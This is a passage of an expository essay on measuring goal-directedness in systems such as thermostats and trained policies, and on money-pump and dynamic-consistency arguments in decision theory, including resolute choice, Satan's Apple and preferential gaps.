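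Shah agreed that this captures much of what people mean by a goal, but he warned against basing arguments about dangerous AI on it. Some of his relatives talk about their laptops as if they had goals, because they have no better way to predict what the laptops will do, but that is no reason to expect the laptops to take over the world. A goal may be the best model available to an observer who knows very little and still be a bad model, so it should also predict accurately in new situations.

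In the first week, "heat at night" describes either controller at least as briefly as "keep the room comfortable", and we can't predict anything from the latter until we add the weather and what a heater does. After two weeks, "heat at night" fits the thermostat only if we list three exceptions. Picking one half-day out of 28 takes about five bits, so the exceptions add about 15 bits, more than half the length of the complete record. "Heat when cold" needs no exceptions, but it describes a reaction just as well as a goal.

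### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace the comparison of lengths with a probability. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent model specifies a goal and derives the outputs from it. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the device models give to the system's recorded actions, and $M_g$ the average for the agent models, each weighted by how plausible the observer finds the models beforehand. If she starts out thinking agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

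$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Their agents can make mistakes. An agent takes the best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. With two actions, one of which is always better, a record of $T$ actions with $k$ mistakes gets

$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{T-k}\varepsilon^k\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}.$$

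For a device that reacts to its context, there is one factor of the same form for each context, where $T$ is now the number of times that context came up and $k$ is the number of times the device took the rarer action in it.

We can try this on the controllers. Suppose the only goal we consider is a comfortable room, and the devices we consider react to the time of day.

| Record | $M_g$ | $M_d$ | Probability of an agent |
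|---|---|---|---|
| Either controller, first week | 1/15 | 1/64 | 0.81 |
| Thermostat, both weeks | 1/29 | 1/81,900 | 0.9996 |
| Timer, both weeks | 1/95,004 | 1/225 | 0.002 |

After one week the timer looks like an agent, but after three mild nights it clearly doesn't. The thermostat's result is much less secure. If the observer considers devices that react to the thermometer instead of the clock, $M_d$ rises to 1/216 and the probability that the thermostat is an agent falls to 0.88. If she also spreads her prior evenly over eight possible goals, seven of which predict the record badly, that probability falls to about one half. Orseau and colleagues likewise treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a device.

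The experiments use a triangle that moves around a maze containing four balloons, and calculate whether a device or an agent better explains its path. The devices react to the square ahead and to their last move, while each agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. An agent was still the better explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple device would hardly ever get there. One triangle followed the walls, which might be described as wanting to avoid them, but it was classified as a device. Another changed its target halfway, and it was classified as an agent only when the models allowed for changes of goal.

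A system can count as an agent here without planning. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that picks moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, but describing it as an agent takes only one line, "it wants to win at Go".

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but that doesn't mean it wants to stop the water. They add that if a system makes only one two-way choice, its behaviour is too short to compress.

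On their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and can step left or right. It goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability

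$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7,$$

and if it steps left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes where it intends only a quarter of the time. Stepping left now gives it the 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to stepping left, provided it has had enough attempts to learn about the ice.

The same method can distinguish the mouse's ends from its means. If someone arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it stands, it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

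We can test the thermostat by replacing its heater with a cooler, which changes what its action does. Changing the weather wouldn't test this, because it changes the thermometer reading, and the rule "heat when cold" already covers that. With the cooler installed, the thermostat would switch it on the next freezing night, the room would get colder, and the thermostat would leave it on. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a finished thermostat isn't an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, since the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't.

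By this reasoning, the timer and the person who set it together also form an agent, because she would have chosen other hours if the nights had been mild. The timetable serves her goal. A more complex controller could pass the test without her if it ran the heater for a few minutes, detected that the temperature was falling, and reversed its rule.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

This test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea of prediction and develop a measure with degrees, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts with a utility function $\mathcal U$ that the system might be maximising. For every level of expected utility the system could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how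 well it does. The result is a set of imaginary agents, $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U}$, that pursue the same goal with every degree of competence. The score of the real policy $\pi$ depends on how much better the best of these predicts its decisions than random guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U}}\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

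Here $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information on which a decision can depend, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

In their example, a mouse can tell whether some cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, each imaginary agent chooses an option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures competence. The best predictor has $\beta=\ln 2$, since

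$$\frac{e^{\ln 2}}{e^{\ln 2}+e^{-\ln 2}}=\frac{2}{2+0.5}=0.8.$$

The mouse's score is therefore

$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln0.5\approx-0.50+0.69=0.19.$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

For the controllers, let a comfortable half-day be worth 1 and an uncomfortable one −1, and let their decisions depend on both the clock and the thermometer. The average scores per decision are then:

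| Weather | Thermostat | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Mild days, freezing nights | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mild days, three nights in seven mild | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Mild days and nights | 0.69 | 0 |
| Freezing days, mild nights | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row looks wrong because the timer now makes the room uncomfortable all the time. MEG gives a high score to perfect failure as well as perfect success, because neither is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest putting a minus sign on the score when a policy does worse than random.

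The second row also depends on an assumption about what information was available to the timer. If we model its decision as depending only on the clock, its score goes back up to 0.69, because most nights are still freezing and heating every night is the best it can do. Someone who wanted a comfortable room but couldn't see a thermometer might choose the same timetable. To tell whether the timer lacks a goal or only lacks information, we would have to give it better information and see whether its heating changed to suit.

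The measure also accounts for how hard a goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a small grid where a simulated agent tries to reach a target without being blown over a cliff. As they enlarged the target, the best policy's score fell, because doing well became weaker evidence of trying. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so looked strongly directed at that part.

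### A giant lookup table

Suppose a controller consists only of a table with an entry for every possible sequence of thermometer readings. Even with just two readings a day, each either "cold" or "warm", there are $2^{730}$ possible sequences for a single year, or more than $10^{219}$. Nobody could build such a table, but it is a useful hard case because its behaviour can match that of any controller.

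If the table's entries match the thermostat's behaviour, the table scores the same as the thermostat on every test so far. With finer readings, the entries could instead match the behaviour of the elaborate controller, which reverses its rule when it detects a cooler. The table would then pass the intervention test too, because it would already contain the instruction to switch the heater off for any sequence in which the room got colder after the heater came on.

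Looking inside the system may not help either. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether we can interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that change correctly with new observations, and its actions as the best ones for some goal given those beliefs. A lookup table has to keep track of the readings so far to find the right entry. We can interpret each sequence of readings as the beliefs it would justify, so a table with good enough entries seems to pass.

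*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a better reason to deny that the table has a goal. According to its definition, a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome to another when it could just as well have preferred the opposite, and it needs a persistent state that records which one it prefers. In a thermostat, this state is the dial setting, and turning it from 19 degrees to 16 changes everything the thermostat does afterwards. The table has no such part, so giving it a new target would mean rewriting very many entries. Those entries are also unlikely to all be right by luck. Whatever filled them in must have worked out how to keep a room comfortable, so the goal seems to belong to that process, as the timetable's goal belongs to the person who set it.

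### Choosing the language, the goals and the interventions

The simplicity test depends on the language of the description. The twitching robot's goal has a very short description in a language with a single symbol for its utility function. Dennett considers a similar trick, in which the sender names each picture and transmits only the name, such as the letter F. But a general system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the longest names take 900 bits. Fernandez adds that changing the programming language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This answers the problem well for long records, but the translator could easily be longer than a record of fourteen half-days. Millhouse (2021) would instead measure the length of the program needed to interpret a physical system as having a given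 pattern. A far-fetched interpretation would then count against a goal even if the goal had a short name.

MEG depends on which goals we consider. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a trivial utility function can fit any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions from the utility function. But a low score may only mean that the chosen variables leave out what the system cares about, so they describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that those variables provide.

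Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. We can always add another detail to the goal, so several goals will always fit the mouse's behaviour. Similarly, a thermostat may be keeping the room at 19 degrees or only keeping its own thermometer there. If we hold a candle under the thermometer on a freezing night, the heater stays off and the room gets cold, which supports the second description. Experiments like this can separate any two goals that would lead to different actions in a situation we can create, but there will always be more possible goals to test.

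Some of their other cases seem less damaging. In one, the grid contains a black hole that catches the mouse whichever way it goes. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the only imaginary agent left is the random one and MEG is zero, although they say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise the situation. Their case of two mice that each try to anticipate the other is a stronger objection. What counts as good play for one mouse then depends on the other's policy, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

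The intervention test depends on which changes we make and how we describe them. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and leave the labelling to the modeller. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in one without them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that to call something an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables can cause its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They consider each of these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them well, though they suggest that predictive power might be a guide.

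Rajcic and Søgaard infer that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems too strong if it means that any answer is as good as another. Once two observers agree on the system's boundary, the variables and the changes to test, an experiment can still show that their predictions about the system are wrong. The purpose of the test also usually settles many of those choices. A landlord who wants a controller for a mild winter only has to vary the weather in his test, and should buy the thermostat. If he is about to replace the heater with an air conditioner, he also has to vary what the switch does, and neither controller will cope with that change.

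## Choices in sequence: keeping to a plan and avoiding sure loss

Most of these tests assume that a system wants the same thing from one choice to the next. What people want often changes, sometimes in ways they can predict. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied agents who value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. He found that, for most ways of discounting delay, the plan that looks best today will stop looking best later, even if everything goes as expected.

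An agent is dynamically consistent if she follows her earlier plan at each later decision point. A man who sets his alarm for six, planning to get up then, but turns it off and goes back to sleep is dynamically inconsistent.

### A preference that reverses as the day approaches

Suppose a woman can have $10 on day 10 or $15 on day 11, and she doesn't have to choose until day 10. She values each amount at that amount divided by one plus the delay in days.

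| Seen from | 10 dollars on day 10 | 15 dollars on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Day 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 15 dollars. On day 9 she is indifferent, and on day 10 she takes the 10. The extra day of waiting always adds one to the number she divides by, which barely changes the value when that number is 11 but halves it when the number is 1. If each day of delay instead multiplied the value by a fixed factor $\delta$, the later reward would be worth $1.5\delta$ times the earlier one on every day up to day 10, and she would never change her mind. Strotz showed that, among discounting rules that depend only on the delay, only this kind prevents reversals.

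On any single day her preferences are consistent, but a dealer can still make money from her. Say she starts with a claim to 10 dollars on day 10. On day 0 the dealer offers to exchange it for 14 dollars on day 11, which she values at about 1.17, so she agrees. On day 10 he offers her 9 dollars immediately for the 14 due the next day. The 14 is now worth only 7 to her, so she agrees again. She ends up with 9 dollars on day 10, when her original claim would have paid her 10.

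### The money pump for cyclic preferences

An agent can lose money in this way even if her preferences never change. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$.

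She has $A$, and a dealer offers her three trades:

1. He offers $C$ for $A$. She prefers three lumps to one, so she accepts.
2. He offers $B$ for $C$. It tastes the same to her and has less sugar, so she accepts.
3. He offers $A$ for $B$ and a penny. It again tastes the same with less sugar, and she thinks this is worth a penny, so she accepts.

She now has the cup she started with and a penny less, an outcome we can call $A^-$. She makes the last trade only if she prefers $A$ to $B$ by enough to pay the penny. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up something for it, however little.

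As with the pizza slices, she loses because she treats each offer as the only choice she will make. If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back from there. She predicts that she would pay for the third trade, so accepting the second would lead to $A^-$. Refusing the second would leave her with $C$, which she prefers to $A^-$. She would therefore refuse it, so accepting the first trade gets her $C$. She accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

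Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version of the money pump. He also thinks the customer has to know the offers in advance for the test to be fair, because a dealer who knows more than his customer can exploit anybody.

### Pumps that survive foresight

A more persistent dealer can still exploit her, as Rabinowicz showed in *Money pump with foresight* (2000). This dealer makes three offers in all and repeats any offer she refuses. She will accept the last offer because he only offers her things she prefers to what she has. Her best course leads to $A^-$ if she accepts the first offer and to $B$ if she refuses it. She prefers $A^-$ to $B$, so she makes all three trades.

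This reasoning assumes that after refusing the first offer, she would still choose rationally and expect to keep doing so. But the same reasoning implies that refusing the first offer is irrational. Someone who has made one irrational choice might make another, and if she expects to, we can no longer work out what she should do at the start.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by having the dealer ask for the penny first. The agent starts with $A$, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

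| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: $C$ for $A$ | $C$ | $A$ | Accept |
| Second: $B$ for $A$ | $B$ | $C$, from the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay a penny and keep $A$ | $A^-$ | $B$, from the second offer | Accept |

She pays a penny to keep the coffee she already had. This time we don't need to assume anything about how she would behave after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then she is still rational, and still trusts herself, when the second offer comes. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would go on to get $C$. But she prefers $B$ to $C$, so she must accept $B$. And since she prefers $A^-$ to $B$, refusing the first offer can't have been rational. The dealer can extend the series to take more than a million dollars from her, as long as a one-cent difference in price never changes which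 cup she prefers.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends a rule that would save her from a sure loss. She should avoid, if she can, any step that may lead to an outcome she wouldn't have chosen from all those available at the start. She wouldn't have chosen $A^-$ when she could have $A$, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that, by the argument above, refusing is still irrational given her preferences.

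He also describes a pump that the rule doesn't stop. A lottery is about to give her $A$, $B$ or $C$, with equal probability. She can pay one penny now to make the dealer go away. If she doesn't, the dealer will wait until she has her cup and then offer to swap it for one she prefers, for two pennies. She would always accept, so refusing to pay now costs her two pennies and still gives her an equal chance of each cup. Paying one penny now is better, although she could have kept the original lottery for free by refusing to pay either time.

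She might instead say that she dislikes getting $A^-$ only when she could have had $A$. This is the same loophole that made Ngo's traveller consistent. Gustafsson closes it by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. That would give the toy coherence theorem the general rule it lacked for deciding when two paths lead to the same result. But we can apply this rule only if we already know what it is rational to care about, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

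The argument also assumes separability, meaning that she chooses at each node only by what can still happen from there. It further assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible one. The dealer therefore doesn't have to exist, so it is no objection that nobody meets such dealers. But for the same reason, we can't use the argument to predict that people with cyclic preferences will lose money. Gustafsson uses further assumptions to build similar money pumps against agents who violate completeness or independence.

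### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction to predict what she will do later, then picks the best plan she would actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best and carries it out, even if she would otherwise have chosen differently later. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

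If the woman waiting for her money has no choice to make before day 10, she takes the 10 dollars whether she is naive or sophisticated, though only the naive chooser is surprised. The two can behave differently if, on day 0, she can hire a friend to collect the money on day 11 and refuse to let her have any of it sooner. The friend charges 2 dollars, which leaves her 13. On day 0 she values this at 13/12, or about 1.08.

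| Chooser | Day 0 | Day 10 | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait and sees no need for the friend | Takes the money | 10 dollars on day 10 |
| Sophisticated | Expects to take the 10 dollars, so hires the friend | Has no choice | 13 dollars on day 11 |
| Resolute | Plans to wait and sees no need for the friend | Waits | 15 dollars on day 11 |

They also respond differently to the dealer who offered 14 dollars on day 11. The naive chooser accepts both exchanges and ends up with 9 dollars. The sophisticated chooser foresees the second exchange, so she turns down the first and keeps her 10 dollars. The resolute chooser accepts the first exchange, refuses the second and gets 14 dollars. Sophistication is therefore enough to avoid a sure loss to the dealer, but the sophisticated chooser still has to pay her friend 2 dollars for something the resolute chooser does for free.

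### When committing, planning and choosing afresh agree

These choosers get different results because the woman values the rewards differently on day 10 than on day 0. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) shows that something similar can happen when an agent's tastes stay the same and she updates every probability correctly.

Yan considers agents who aren't sure which probabilities to use, so they work with a range and judge each option by its worst expected value within that range. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks the probability of high demand is between 0.3 and 0.7. She is waiting for a signal that has probability 0.8 if demand is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the signal arrives, Bayes' rule will change her range to roughly 0.63 to 0.90. A gamble that wins 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low would then have a worst expected value of about 0.26, so she plans to take a safe payment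 of 0.3 instead. But when the signal arrives, she builds a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 around her latest best estimate of 0.8. The gamble's worst expected value is now 0.4, so she takes the gamble instead of the payment.

Yan compares three procedures. The agent can commit to a whole plan at the start. She can plan recursively, working back from the last stage with her original range and considering the worst case separately at each stage. Or she can choose afresh, building a new range at every stage while anticipating her later choices. Yan proves that all three agree at every point in every finite problem if and only if two conditions hold.

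One condition is that every gamble has the same value whether the agent considers the worst case stage by stage or for the whole gamble at once. This can fail for a bet that pays out if two tosses of a coin differ. Suppose the coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. With either bias, the chance of winning is $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$. But if the agent reconsiders which bias is worst after seeing the first toss, the worst-case chance of winning falls to 0.3. The other condition is that a newly built range gives every gamble the same worst-case value as the old range does after updating.

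The proof's central step is simple and convincing. If two procedures value a gamble differently, they will lead to different choices when the alternative is a safe payment between the two values. The theorem covers only agents who judge by the worst case, so it doesn't apply to Strotz's changing tastes. But the shopkeeper's example is enough to show that an agent can learn correctly and still fail to keep to her plans.

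### Arguments for and against resolute choice

Resolute choosers do well by the standards they had at the start. In the money pump that starts with a request for a penny, someone who decides to refuse every offer, and does so, keeps both her coffee and her penny. A defender of resolute choice can add that an agent has a practical reason to carry out her plan, because the plan gives her more than she would have got without one.

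Gustafsson answers that this is a good reason to adopt the plan, but not to finish it. By day 10, the woman is choosing between waiting and taking 10 dollars now, and she prefers the 10 dollars. What she would have got without a plan is no longer the alternative. If her preferences already include everything she cares about, then by waiting she chooses what she herself considers worse.

She might avoid this conflict if adopting a plan changed her preferences. But if someone with cyclic preferences can escape the pump only by giving them up, the original preferences still look irrational. Adopting a plan might instead make her unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can clearly break their plans. In both cases she also gains an option that wasn't in the original tree, much like hiring the friend. The dealer could find her in a situation where that option costs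 too much.

Another possibility is that she cares about keeping to her plans. Some philosophers describe this as a second-order preference for steadfastness, but Gustafsson argues that it belongs with her other preferences, since those are supposed to include everything she cares about. He also questions why she would care about steadfastness for its own sake. Her reasons for the plan no longer apply, and the chance to keep $A$ for free may already be gone, so regretting that loss is like worrying about a sunk cost. A milder form of resoluteness, keeping to a plan unless she prefers not to, doesn't help her here, though it matters for agents whose preferences have gaps.

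The argument about sunk costs seems weaker than the others. If she breaks one resolution, she may find it harder to trust the next, and even a separable chooser can take that future consequence into account. She might also want to be someone who does what she decided to do, which is no stranger than the musician's wish to play the whole song. Gustafsson has to show that such a wish is irrational, which is harder than showing that the plan no longer serves her other wishes.

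The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the disagreement is about how to judge an agent's success. We can judge her by her preferences over the options still open at each moment, which supports backward induction, or by her preferences over the plans available at the start, which supports the complaint that she paid for something she could have kept. Thoma argues that money-pump arguments need both standards and that neither justifies the other. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for an agent who satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so a conflict supports his conclusion that an agent who violates them is irrational.

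### Satan's Apple

The two standards can conflict for an agent with perfectly orderly preferences if the series of choices is infinite. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden.

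Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the outcomes in the story. The first piece is half the apple and has a utility of 1/2, the next is a quarter and has a utility of 1/4, and so on. Expulsion has a utility of −10. Satan makes his offers faster and faster, and finishes them all in two minutes.

Eve does better to take any given piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more is still a finite number. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra apple. But if she takes every piece, her total is

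$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}-10=1-10=-9.$$

She could have had 0 by refusing everything, or almost 1 by taking the first hundred pieces and stopping.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve can ignore the argument for taking every piece if she has to choose the whole set at once. They compare her to a man choosing an outfit. One pair of his trousers is better than all his others, whatever else he wears. If he has finitely many outfits, one of them must be best, and it must include those trousers. Eve has no best set, because she can improve any finite set by adding a piece, so they think she should just take some large finite number.

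When the offers come one at a time, the answer depends on how her choices affect each other. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. If she has a way to bind herself irrevocably, she can take a million pieces and stop. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself and is certain that no choice she makes will influence a later one, rationality requires her to take every piece. An ordinary plan to stop after a million doesn't help, because the next piece will still be worth having when she gets there.

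To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about her. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should reason the same way. On this view, Eve is rational, and her only problem is that she can't bind herself. They reject special rules of rationality for whole series of decisions, because a person faces only one decision at a time. Rabinowicz takes a similar view of resolute choice. He accepts that a resolute chooser can't be exploited, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to actions one by one.

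The story is also a problem for money-pump arguments in general. Suppose the pieces are payments of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the penalty is a fine of 10 dollars. Eve then loses 9 dollars that she could have kept, even though all she wants is more money. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, conclude that if no proposed solution to such cases works, money-pump arguments are invalid, because agents with no obvious defect can be money-pumped.

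Gustafsson has an answer for a similar case, in which a dealer pays an agent more and more at each trade but takes everything back, with an extra charge, if she never stops. Refusing one offer ends the series, so if she expected to accept every offer, she would do better to refuse the first. Rationality therefore can't require her to accept them all. This answer doesn't work for Eve, because Satan still offers her the other pieces after she refuses one. If she expects to take all the rest, refusing the first piece leaves her with −9.5 instead of −9.

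### The Binding Principle

According to Meacham, this defence of Eve assumes what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Agents can bind themselves if they have an extra option that leads directly to the result of a plan, as hiring the friend does. Willpower alone wouldn't help Eve as long as she follows standard decision theory, because she would still choose whatever that theory recommends at each step.

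He objects that giving Eve this option changes her situation, when the question was what she should do without it. He compares the principle to a defence of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause. In the case he discusses, Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting for him there. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to prefer the other. If the man could decide by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving. But he has no such coin, so knowing how well he would do with one doesn't help him. Working well for someone with the coin doesn't excuse the theory, just as working well for someone omniscient wouldn't.

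Meacham accepts that Eve's inability to bind herself would be an excuse if no decision rule could do better without binding, but some rules can. Under McClennen's rule, she would stop wherever she had planned to stop. Under Meacham's own rule, she would do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. Neither rule requires any extra options.

This seems to defeat the excuse, but it doesn't settle what Eve should do. Arntzenius and colleagues can still ask why she should refuse the million-and-first piece when taking it would do her good and change nothing else. A resolute chooser has to answer the same question on day 10. Eve has no reason to refuse unless she may consider, besides the choice in front of her, the rule that produces all her choices, which gives her an excellent reason.

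### Shared ends without coordination

A sure loss can have different causes. The coffee drinker loses money through a series of trades because her preferences run in a circle. All her agent-moments share these preferences, so the fault is there before the first trade. The preferences of the woman with the discounted rewards are not circular on any one day, but the dealer profits from her because her preferences on day 10 conflict with those on day 0.

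That conflict remains even when she avoids the loss. The sophisticated chooser turns down the dealer's first exchange and keeps her 10 dollars, but only because she treats her later self as someone whose behaviour she has to work around. On day 0 she would still pay 2 dollars to prevent her later self from making the decision. An observer therefore couldn't conclude that she was pursuing one goal over time just from seeing that dealers never made money from her.

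Eve's agent-moments do share a goal, which ranks all her outcomes without cycles. None of them wants to undo what another has done, yet together they get her expelled from the garden. Like the advisers in their cubicles, they can't make one choice depend on the others. Adviser 37 could help keep her there only by treating his decision as part of a joint policy, and caring about Eve doesn't by itself give him a reason to do that.

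## Agents whose preferences have gaps

The coffee drinker always preferred the next cup to the one she had, so the dealer could trade her back to the cup she started with. Someone else might have no preference at all between what she has and what the dealer offers. Her preferences then violate the completeness axiom, but it isn't obvious that a dealer could profit from this. Whether he could matters because Gustafsson's money pumps against agents who violate the other axioms assume complete preferences.

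### A gap is different from a tie

Suppose a woman has job offers from an accountancy firm and an orchestra, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, one more dollar of salary from either employer would make her prefer that job. But she may still have no preference after the firm adds a dollar. Let $A$ be the accountancy job, $A^+$ the same job at slightly higher pay, and $B$ the orchestra job. She prefers $A^+$ to $A$, but has no preference between $B$ and either of them. Philosophers call this a preferential gap between $A$ and $B$.

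Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, models such gaps as an imprecise exchange rate between two things the agent cares about. Suppose the accountancy job scores 10 for money and 0 for enjoyment, and the orchestra job scores the reverse. The woman gives enjoyment a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, but can't be more exact, and gives money the rest. She prefers one job to another only if it has the higher weighted score at both ends of that range.

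| Job | Money | Enjoyment | Value if enjoyment has weight 0.4 | Value if enjoyment has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A^+$ | 11 | 0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| $A$ | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| $A^-$ | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| $B$ | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The raise increases the accountancy job's score in both of the last two columns, but the orchestra job still scores higher in the last one. The accountancy job would need a money score above 15 to score higher in both.

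No single utility function describes her preferences. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, $A$ and $B$ would have equal utility, and so would $B$ and $A^+$. Then $A$ and $A^+$ would also have equal utility, but she prefers $A^+$. The same problem arises if we say that she must pick something and that her pick reveals a preference or a tie. Suppose she sometimes takes $A$ over $B$ and sometimes the reverse, does the same with $A^+$ and $B$, but always takes $A^+$ over $A$. Neither a preference nor a tie between jobs $A$ and $B$ fits all these choices.

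### Single-souring and single-sweetening

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump, now known as single-souring, against an agent with a gap. The woman has $A$, and a recruiter offers her $B$ in exchange. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer $A$. He then offers her $A^-$, a return to the firm at slightly lower pay. She may accept this too, since she doesn't prefer $B$ to $A^-$. She ends up with $A^-$ when she could have kept $A$.

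In single-sweetening, she again has $A$ and the recruiter offers $B$, but this time he will then offer $A^+$ to anyone who accepts $B$. She may refuse $B$, since she doesn't prefer it to $A$. If she refuses, she keeps $A$ when she could have had $A^+$.

Her preferences allow these losses but don't make them inevitable. In both cases she could have avoided the loss without taking anything she liked less, whereas the coffee drinker could escape her money pump only by refusing a cup she preferred.

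### What the theorems assume

Thornley, who wrote the essay against coherence theorems mentioned earlier, claims that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated strategies. This is true of the theorems people usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey assume completeness and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they don't limit what she may want.

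Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose each policy has a score in each possible state of the world. A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. According to the theorem, the undominated policies are the ones that maximise expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. But the theorem assumes complete preferences, because it requires a single score for each result, and the woman with two job offers has two scores for each.

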